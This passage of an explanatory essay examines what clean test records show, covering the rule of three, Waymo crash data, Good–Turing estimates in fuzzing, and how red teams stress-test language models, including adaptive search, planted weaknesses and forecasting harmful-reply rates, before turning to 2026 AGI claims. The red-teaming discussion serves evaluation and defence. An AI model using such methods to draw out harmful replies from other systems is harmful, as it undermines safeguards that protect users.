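The early scores were nevertheless low. OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but it passed fewer than half of the tasks in the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam and fewer than 10% in the hardest. The main combinations of model and harness averaged below 1% on the hardest tier. Much stronger models have appeared since.

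A benchmark can use real work and still search for failures. The professionals who wrote the tasks for *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about spreadsheets, each started from a piece of work on which leading AI models had already failed them. So a low score on it doesn't estimate how often AI fails at spreadsheets, however realistic the files are.

If a benchmark's makers publish results for each trade, readers can apply their own weights. Suppose a system completes 80% of data-analysis projects and 20% of architecture projects. It scores 50% if the two trades count equally, and 68% if data analysis makes up four fifths of the work. But readers can't correct for a trade that the makers left out, or for a standard of acceptable work that they disagree with.

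## Driverless cars and red teams: what a search that finds nothing shows

Graders still find plenty of faults in AI freelance work, but in other fields a system may pass every test it gets. If those tests resemble real use, we can easily calculate an upper limit on how often the system is likely to fail.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a system fails on one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A failure rate becomes hard to believe when it would have made the clean record unlikely, and statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

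> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, for example, the bound is about 1%. The bound is the failure rate p at which n clean trials in a row would have a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

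The 95% refers to how reliable the method is over many repeated tests. If the true failure rate were 1%, a test of 300 trials would find no failures only about 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system fails less than 1% of the time also depends on what the tester knew about it beforehand. A single failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n.

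### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

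The table gives the miles needed to answer this question and two harder ones at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
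| A rate better than human drivers', if it is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A test that requires 275 million miles without a death would often fail a safe fleet. A fleet five times as safe as American drivers would still have at least one death over that distance about 45% of the time. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Developers therefore cannot establish how safe driverless cars are by test-driving them before release. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), it may be impossible to gauge their safety accurately until a great many are on the road, where a bad crash could turn the public against them. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing test drives with simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, along with regulations that officials revise as evidence comes in.

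### What Waymo's miles established

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and counts every crash, regardless of who caused it.

| Kind of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
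| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |

At the human rate, those miles would have produced about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, but Waymo's cars had about three. The gap is far too large to be chance, though it varies by type of crash. Compared with the human rate, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

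An outside study found a smaller but still large benefit. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers counted only crashes that they judged, from the descriptions, a person would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

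Waymo's total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that does not show that Waymo's cars are less deadly than American drivers. The company groups deaths with serious injuries, so its crash rates do not show that those miles were free of deaths. The American average also covers every kind of road and weather, and Waymo advises against using it as a benchmark.

Waymo's benchmark covers surface streets in cities with little snow, not freeways. The company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to stop driving on the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three cars had entered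 an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade on Interstate 280.

Waymo had already paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond to construction zones. The department said the new incursion happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions." Waymo then suspended freeway driving in other states too. Its cars kept driving on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

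Waymo said that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed its crash figures even if the figures had covered freeways. A car that drives in among road workers has failed even if it hits no one, but crash figures leave out failures that don't cause a crash.

A large mileage total can also include very little driving in rare conditions. If one mile in 100,000 ran past an active closure, 271 million miles would include about 2,700 such miles. A perfect record on them would show only that the failure rate near closures was below about one per 900 miles.

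These incidents count against any claim that Waymo's cars can handle every situation a competent driver can, but they don't contradict its claim about average crash rates on surface streets, which the evidence supports well. The attempt to get round the police blockade is the better counterexample, because few competent drivers would try that. People sometimes drive into closed lanes by mistake, so a comparison with average drivers would need to measure how often they do.

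### Where the rule breaks down for language models

The rule of three assumes that the trials come from the conditions of use, that they are independent, and that the system does not change. Waymo's city miles meet the first assumption well because paying passengers choose the trips. Tests of language models often fall short on all three assumptions.

Testers usually write the questions themselves, and users then ask about things no tester considered. Some users also want the model to fail. Someone who finds a request that makes it fail can send it thousands of times and share it, so a failure too rare to appear in a random sample can become common within a day.

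A test can have far fewer independent trials than prompts. Ten thousand prompts may be rewordings of 20 ideas. If all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the tester has only 20 trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 14%, not 0.03%. Tests of driverless cars have this problem too. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so the three Waymo cars that drove into the construction zone on Highway 101 were hardly independent trials.

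Developers also keep changing the system by updating the model, rewriting its standing instructions, adjusting its filters and connecting it to new tools. Trials that found no failures in the old version are evidence about the new one only if the changes did not affect the results, and checking that takes further tests. An AI agent that keeps notes between tasks can change even without an update, because its later behaviour depends on its earlier notes.

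### Very low failure rates

Even when all the assumptions hold, testing cannot show that life-critical systems are as reliable as people expect them to be. Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA's Langley Research Center in the early 1990s, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aircraft designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

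Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which forecast future failures from the record of past ones as programmers find and fix bugs, but these also need far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and run them side by side. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours.

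That figure holds only if failures are independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption on 27 separately written versions of one program and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. A developer who uses one language model to check another risks the same kind of shared failure.

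Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest." A short calculation shows how modest. If a tester starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after n clean trials the chance that the next m trials will also be clean is

> (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 1,000 clean trials, the chance of another 1,000 clean ones is about 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. A tester with good reasons to expect a very low failure rate, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof, can start from a more favourable assumption and get a better forecast. But then most of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the tests.

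Butler and Finelli's result therefore applies to testing alone and does not rule out other kinds of evidence. Waymo describes its crash record as a check after the fact. Before it releases new software, it relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

A long test often turns up a few failures, and the tester then wants to know what else might be waiting. Alan Turing devised an estimate for this kind of problem during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953:

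> chance that the next test shows a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

If five failure types each appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, the chance that the next test will produce a new type is about 5/10,000, or 0.05%.

To see why, imagine that one of the 10,000 tests, picked at random, had come last. It would have shown a new type only if no other test had shown the same type, which is true of exactly five tests. The next test therefore has roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of showing a new type. Because this estimate is based on only five types, the true chance could easily be half or double it.

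The estimate gives the combined chance of all the unseen types, but not how many there are or how serious they are. A combined chance of 0.05% could come from one type that appears in one test in 2,000, or from 500 types that each appear in one test in a million. Either way, a service that handled a million similar requests on its first day would have about 500 failures of unseen types.

Software testers use the Good–Turing estimate in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. In 2018 Marcel Böhme proposed treating a fuzzing run as ecologists treat a survey of species, with each path through the program's code as a species. If 20 of ten million inputs each took a path that no other input took, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about two in a million. An input that triggers an undiscovered crash usually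 takes a new path, so this probability is also a rough ceiling on the chance that the next input triggers a new crash, even if the fuzzer has found none yet. Testers can use it to decide when to stop fuzzing.

Many fuzzers concentrate on variants of inputs that have already reached new code. The inputs then no longer come from a fixed distribution, which biases the simple estimate, as Böhme and two colleagues explained in 2021. Red teams that follow up their own discoveries have the same problem.

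With language models, the estimate depends heavily on how testers sort failures into types. It will be high if every misread clock face is its own type, because the test will then produce many types seen only once. If they all count as "clock reading," there may be no types seen only once, and the estimate will be zero. A zero means only that tests of this kind have stopped finding new types of failure. A zero from ordinary play would not have ruled out KataGo's weakness to rings, which such play had not exposed.

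### From a small test to a large deployment

The rule of three does not distinguish a near failure from an easy pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from a small test by measuring how close each clean result came to failure. A request that received a safe answer may still have had a one-in-a-million chance of receiving a harmful one. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. California's order used similar reasoning without the mathematics, since the department treated repeated entries into work zones as a serious hazard before anyone had been hurt.

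A few requests usually carry most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues looked only at the worst results. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, they found that it approximately follows

> −log(−log Q(n)) = c + k log n,

where c and k are constants that they fitted to the ten highest values in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

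An invented example shows what the formula implies. A tester measures 1,000 requests and finds the values in the first two rows.

| Worst request out of | Chance of a harmful reply | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

Here every tenfold increase in the number of requests halves the number of zeros in the worst request's odds of getting a harmful reply, so one in 100 becomes one in 10. If the tester had sent each of the 1,000 requests once, the test would almost certainly have found no harmful replies. In a deployment 100 times as large, the worst request would get a harmful reply one time in ten.

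Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

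Risk can also build up without any single bad request. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, again more accurately than the simpler method did.

These forecasts are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. The simulated deployments were also at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests, and going from 1,000 test requests to the billions that models process every day means extrapolating by a factor of a million or more. The test and deployment requests came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies, as real ones can.

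Most of the experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence or keyword, which the researchers could read directly from the model's internal probabilities. This misses harmful replies that are worded differently. In a smaller experiment, they sent each request 100 times or more and checked the full replies for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Outsiders who see only a model's text would have to use this slower method.

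### What red teams miss

When a red team finds no failures, the rule of three doesn't give a valid upper bound on the system's failure rate, because the team doesn't sample its trials from ordinary use and chooses each one based on what it has learned so far. The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly the team searched.

Many red-team engagements are too short. If a team needs 200 hours on average to find a certain weakness, and is equally likely to find it at any moment, it will miss that weakness in 82% of 40-hour engagements.

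Testers with similar backgrounds tend to look in the same places, which can make a search seem more complete than it is. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and another finds 15, five of which are on the first team's list. The first team has found a third of the second team's weaknesses. If it has also found a third of all weaknesses, there are about 60 in total, and the two teams together have found only 30 of them. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. If the teams had trained together and tried similar things, they might have had ten findings in common. The same calculation would then give a total of 30, of which they had found 25, and the search would look nearly finished.

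Measuring coverage by categories fixed in advance also hides gaps. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure coverage as the share of listed categories in which a search has found at least one failure. Their automated search of the open model GPT-OSS-20B reached full coverage of six categories, but a seventh that nobody had thought of would not have lowered the score.

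With the same number of queries, the automated search found 47 confirmed weaknesses and human experts found 12. The comparison covers only one model, and it somewhat favors the automated search because a person may spend an hour thinking about a single query. Still, a company that relied only on those experts would have missed most of the weaknesses the search found.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, supports the same conclusion about fixed lists of tests. It compares them with an adaptive search, which uses each result to decide what to test next. The search first spread its tests over all the risk categories, then ran more tests in those where failures had appeared. It found a higher failure rate and a higher average risk score than the fixed list for every system with results from both methods. This held for text-only models and for agents that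 use tools.

Zhang and colleagues caution that these figures do not measure how often models fail in real use. But in some of their examples, a model handled the listed case safely and failed on an adapted version of it. A perfect score on a fixed list is therefore weak evidence even about requests that closely resemble those on the list.

The search's findings also depended on which models wrote the tests and which judged the replies. When other models reviewed the verdicts, they mostly agreed on whether a reply was a failure but agreed less on how serious the failure was. If a judge overlooks a certain kind of failure, an adaptive search records a pass and then looks elsewhere.

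Readers can allow for these weaknesses only if they know what the testers did. They can't tell from "Experts tested the model and found no serious problems" whether the testers worked for an afternoon or a year.

### What a clean report has to state

For a report of no failures to carry weight, readers need to be able to work out what the search would have found if it had been there. The report should state:

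- which version of the system the testers used, with which harness and safeguards, and what the developer has changed since;
- what would have counted as a failure, and who or what judged it;
- whether the testers sampled real use, worked through a fixed list or hunted, and who chose the categories;
- how many people took part, for how many hours, with how many queries and how much access to the system;
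- how many distinct ideas they tried, as well as how many prompts;
- what backgrounds the testers had, and how far separate teams' findings overlapped;
- the near misses and minor failures, and when the search last turned up something new;
- how many known failures the testers caught when someone planted them.

A developer can test the testers by planting weaknesses in a copy of the model. If they find only four of ten, then finding none in the real model is weak evidence that it has none. Even if they find all ten, they could still be missing up to about 26% of weaknesses of that kind, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Natural weaknesses may also be harder to find than planted ones.

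If the testers sampled real use, they can also estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose graders find no failures in 3,000 conversations drawn at random from a month's use, and they catch 80% of planted failures. Then, with 95% confidence, the failure rate that month was below about 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or one in 800. A service with a million conversations a day could have more than 1,000 failures daily and still be under that limit.

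## The AGI claims of 2026: who must prove what

In 2026 several prominent people announced that AI had reached general intelligence. Critics said the claimants had not proved it, and some claimants replied that no evidence would satisfy the critics. Who is right depends first on what each claimant asserted.

### Three claims, none of them explicitly universal

The most carefully argued claim came from four researchers in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at the University of California San Diego. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal Nature, argued that current large language models (LLMs) amount to AGI by reasonable standards. In Johnson's account for the university, Eddy Keming Chen compared the models with individual people: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current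 LLMs do too." Every individual fails at many tasks, so one failure by a model cannot refute this claim.

Greg Brockman's claim in September was vaguer than his line about the "AGI era" suggests. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to Siegler. In an interview recorded before the launch, he said that most people would place the threshold at the previous model, Astra or the next one, according to 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*. It is therefore unclear even which system his claim is about.

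On September 6 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived," and credited Astra. Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). His financial interest doesn't make the claim false. A bigger problem is that he had already made the same claim in March, as *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported. At the time, leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so what he meant by AGI in March did not require the skill at unfamiliar games that Astra later showed.

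*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) says neither executive specified a definition, test or threshold. The Next Web reports that Brockman did use a definition, which it quotes from OpenAI's charter as "systems generally smarter than humans." The charter's wording is different. It requires AGI to outperform humans only at "most" economically valuable work, so Astra could fail at many tasks and still meet that definition.

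None of the three claims is explicitly universal, then, but many readers will think they are, because other people use AGI to mean the ability to learn or do anything a person can. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls this an illusion of consensus, in which people who share a word assume they also share a goal. *Turing cycles*, a reply to the Nature article, adds that AGI suggests something close to superintelligence even when a writer says explicitly that they mean less.

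### No person can do everything

Chen and colleagues base their case on how we judge people. Nobody knows everything, even in their own specialty, or can do every cognitive task, so if general intelligence required perfection or universality, no human would have it. They argue that it requires breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains.

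They answer several familiar objections by comparing models with people. Models invent facts, but people have false memories and biases. Models lack bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. No person can control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, so a mind can have general intelligence without every ability that other kinds of mind have.

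Chen and colleagues sort positive evidence into tiers of increasing difficulty, much as an examiner would for a person. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson notes that in March 2025 other researchers at the university found that people in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real humans. The next tier includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, but very few people make these, so Chen and colleagues don't require them of a machine.

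They also object to sceptics who say that models only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. When a model solves such a problem, the sceptics predict failure on a slightly harder one. Because they change the prediction after each success, it can never turn out wrong and so doesn't test anything.

This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a less convincing one for the claim that the tiers measure the same thing in models as in people. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly read a clock and remember yesterday's conversation, so an examiner can safely skip the easy questions. Models don't fit that pattern, as their scores on clock faces show. Chen and colleagues can fairly reply that a mind unlike ours will have gaps in unfamiliar places, but then they would need to say how many gaps, and how large, would count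 against general intelligence.

### Success on tests and robustness to novelty

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in Nature and published a longer version. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that general intelligence originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar circumstances. A benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and developers can train for it. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by using conversational tricks on inexpert judges.

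Their best evidence comes from medicine. In tests of health AI, models stayed accurate when researchers removed information the models should have needed, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. A high score on such tests is weak evidence of how a model would do with patients.

In another experiment, models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while models tended to answer confidently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use this to argue that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. They compare the models with pigeons that learned in 1964 to pick out photographs containing people, including new ones, without any wider ability to reason. But the difference in confidence is itself a difference in behaviour, and a test that scored confidence would have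 detected it. The experiment therefore supports broadening tests more than abandoning them.

Other parts of the reply are weaker. It cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but productivity also depends on prices, laws and how quickly firms reorganise. It also describes AI's mathematical successes as isolated cases that recombine known techniques. They are no longer isolated, since OpenAI had published results on 372 open problems by October 2026, and most human proofs also recombine known techniques.

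Nor does the older definition they cite settle the matter. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments therefore count for more. This is a weighted total, so an agent can fail in many environments and still score well. Legg and Hutter set no threshold for general intelligence, and nobody can calculate the score exactly.

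Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, goes further than Quattrociocchi and colleagues. He argues that a known mechanism, statistical text prediction, already explains what language models do, so to establish AGI someone would have to show behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully account for. It is hard to see how any machine could meet that standard, since whatever a machine does follows from how it works. People would also fail it if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely.

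*Turing cycles* rejects the question of whether current AI has human-level intelligence. It describes such intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so current AI has it in some senses and lacks it in others. That is probably the most accurate short answer, but it doesn't explain how to test a particular claim.

### Three ways to allot the burden

Under the usual rule of debate, whoever makes a claim has to support it. A claimant might do so by showing success across a list of tasks that both sides accept. This method suits claims about "most" tasks, and Chen and colleagues use a rough version of it in their tiers, though they chose the list themselves. A list cannot establish a universal claim, because it always leaves something out, and it also gives developers a target to train for.

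The burden can instead fall on the sceptic, who has to produce a counterexample. This is an efficient way to test a universal claim, but it treats the claim as true until someone looks hard enough. Kamradt's criterion, that AGI arrives when people can no longer find tasks that only people can do, has this weakness. Sceptics also need access to the model. Marcus (2026) complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that enthusiasts had seen the model before its release and sceptics had not. No sceptic could refute Huang's claim with a counterexample, because he never said what would count as a failure.

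Sceptics make universal claims too. The claim that "language models will always fail on truly new problems" covers every future model and every new problem, so one clear success refutes it. Someone who makes this claim has as much to prove as someone who says that a model can do everything.

In a third arrangement, both sides agree on the tasks and thresholds before they know the results. This takes negotiation, and the tasks may look badly chosen a few years later, but neither side can easily change the criteria once the results are known.

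### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The best-known attempt at this is *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024. It records a bet between Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They wrote that four of the tasks could be expected of ordinary adults, two required expertise, and four would push the limits of the most proficient people. They did not specify which tasks belonged to which group, but the grouping in the table fits those counts.

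| Level | Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film | Knows when to laugh, explains the characters and plot twists, invents nothing |
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new novel | Answers questions reliably, going beyond the literal text |
| Ordinary adult | Write short biographies and obituaries | New York Times length and quality, no obvious inventions |
| Ordinary adult | Learn a new video game | Masters the basics of almost any game within minutes or hours and solves original puzzles in it |
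| Expert | Write legal briefs | Cogent and persuasive, no invented cases |
| Expert | Write software | More than 10,000 lines without bugs, from a plain-language description |
| Most proficient | Write books | Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction |
| Most proficient | Write screenplays | Oscar-calibre |
| Most proficient | Make scientific discoveries | Nobel-calibre and paradigm-shifting |
| Most proficient | Translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | 20 out of 20 papers from different areas |

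AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. The bet allows about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. It also allows some tailoring, but not ten completely separate systems. A panel that both men accept will judge the results, which may take months.

If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. Brundage breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 10/11, or about 91%. If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need about an 89% chance of success for him to break even. Marcus gains on average whenever the chance that AI succeeds is below 91%, so the terms of the bet include a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

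The threshold of eight has some odd effects. A system that does everything in the first two groups has only six successes and needs two more from the hardest group. An ordinary adult who did all four of the adult tasks would lose badly. Yet a system could win while unable to follow a film or a novel, which is the kind of gap sceptics point to. The two men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not agree that seven would be evidence against it.

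Most of the thresholds, such as "Pulitzer-calibre" and "almost any new video game", also depend heavily on the panel's judgment. Only the proof-checking task has a full numerical score, which was added because the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original version. The revised task covers only proofs that use results already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that can be connected to them with a limited amount of extra reading. Marcus and Brundage left that limit to be announced. They revised the task publicly and before any result, so the change is a clarification rather than a retreat.

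On September 3, 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. The evidence on at least two of them looks stronger than that suggests. Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to learning new video games, though the benchmark's games are small and simple. The AGI Society reports that Astra also formalised and verified OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This was one proof rather than 20 papers, but proof-checking is probably no longer far out of reach.

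Marcus could be right that no AI has done any of the tasks and still lose the bet, because the bet depends on whether the tasks are technically feasible. The judges cannot rule out a task just because nobody has tried it, so an untested ability counts for neither side until they arrange a test.

### Ten domains and what their average hides

Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which sets a different standard. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." The paper starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. The definition adapts ten of the broad abilities and gives each a tenth of the total score.

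| Domain (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

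GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage is more informative than its total score. It means GPT-5 could not stably learn from its own recent experience, however well it did at mathematics. A later model with the same zero and a ten in every other domain would total 90%. So would a system that scored nine in every domain, but the two would be very different to work with. The lowest domain score distinguishes them, since it is zero for the first and nine for the second. So does the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is zero if any score is zero.

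Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring 100% for AGI. Their version of the claim is therefore universal over a stated list, and one confirmed gap refutes it. Chen and colleagues' objection again has some force here, because the battery includes keeping a beat and judging music. A tone-deaf professor would score below 100%, yet no one would doubt that she has general intelligence. The definition covers abilities that educated people *often* have, and no one educated person is sure to have them all.

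The list also describes kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can test them by hand or with the best methods available at the time. That makes the list harder to train for, but two testers could reach different totals. They could easily disagree about memory, for example. If the software around a model saves notes and returns them later, testers would have to decide whether the system has learned something or only looked it up.

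### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared the model with many of the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI, including Alan Turing's imitation game, the Marcus–Brundage tasks and the Nilsson Employment Test. The society concluded that AGI has no generally accepted test. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

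Astra's scores vary widely. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. The model scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Because nobody set pass marks beforehand, supporters and critics can each cite a score that suits them. With so many proposed tests, a capable model will almost certainly pass at least one and fail at least one.

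Much of the evidence in the society's table comes from systems other than Astra. The table relies on earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. The Navier–Stokes solution came from an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra. That result may help Brundage, whose bet allows more than one system, but it does not show that Astra is AGI.

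### Barring the monsters

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a pattern that fits much of this argument in *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64). His example was Euler's rule that a solid with flat faces satisfies

> V − E + F = 2,

where V, E and F are its numbers of corners, edges and faces. An ordinary cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A defender can say that the hollow cube is a monster and not a real polyhedron. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It saves the rule by changing the meaning of a word, and nobody learns anything about solids.

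He contrasted it with better replies. A defender can openly restrict the rule to a safer class, such as solids without hollows or dents. Better still, the defender can find the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube and add the condition that step needs. The corrected rule covers fewer solids, but it explains why the hollow cube is an exception.

Defenders of AI claims have used all these replies. Someone who responds to a model misreading a clock by saying that reading clocks was never part of intelligence is monster-barring. OpenAI did better in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute. It found a cause for Sol's failures, the loss of private reasoning between moves, and tested that explanation by changing the settings. The corrected claim has to include the condition that Sol keeps its private reasoning between moves.

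To exclude a task fairly, a claimant should have a reason that does not depend on the model's failure, and should exclude successes on that task as well. If clock reading is outside the domain, a later model's perfect score on clocks can't count as evidence of AGI. The claimant also has to restate the claim in its narrower form.

Critics can bar successes in the same way. They do what Euler's defender did when they set a task, see a model do it, and then decide that the task never required intelligence. A critic may have honest reasons to replace a test, such as evidence that practice made it easy, but should first concede the claim that the old test addressed. The ARC Prize Foundation avoided barring a success in this way, because its warning about what ARC-AGI-3 could prove came before Astra's success.

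Forrester, a consultancy, has made this charge against Marcus by name. According to its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus answered Huang by complaining of "no evidence and no definitions" and pointed to the ten tasks in his bet. Forrester objects that he had helped write the Hendrycks definition and then moved to harder requirements, some of them closer to superintelligence. The bet is ten months older than the definition, so Marcus did not invent new hurdles. But he now supports two standards, and a system could meet one and fail the other. Forrester is right that it is strange to require a Nobel-calibre discovery from a system that only has to match a well-educated adult.

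### Physical tasks

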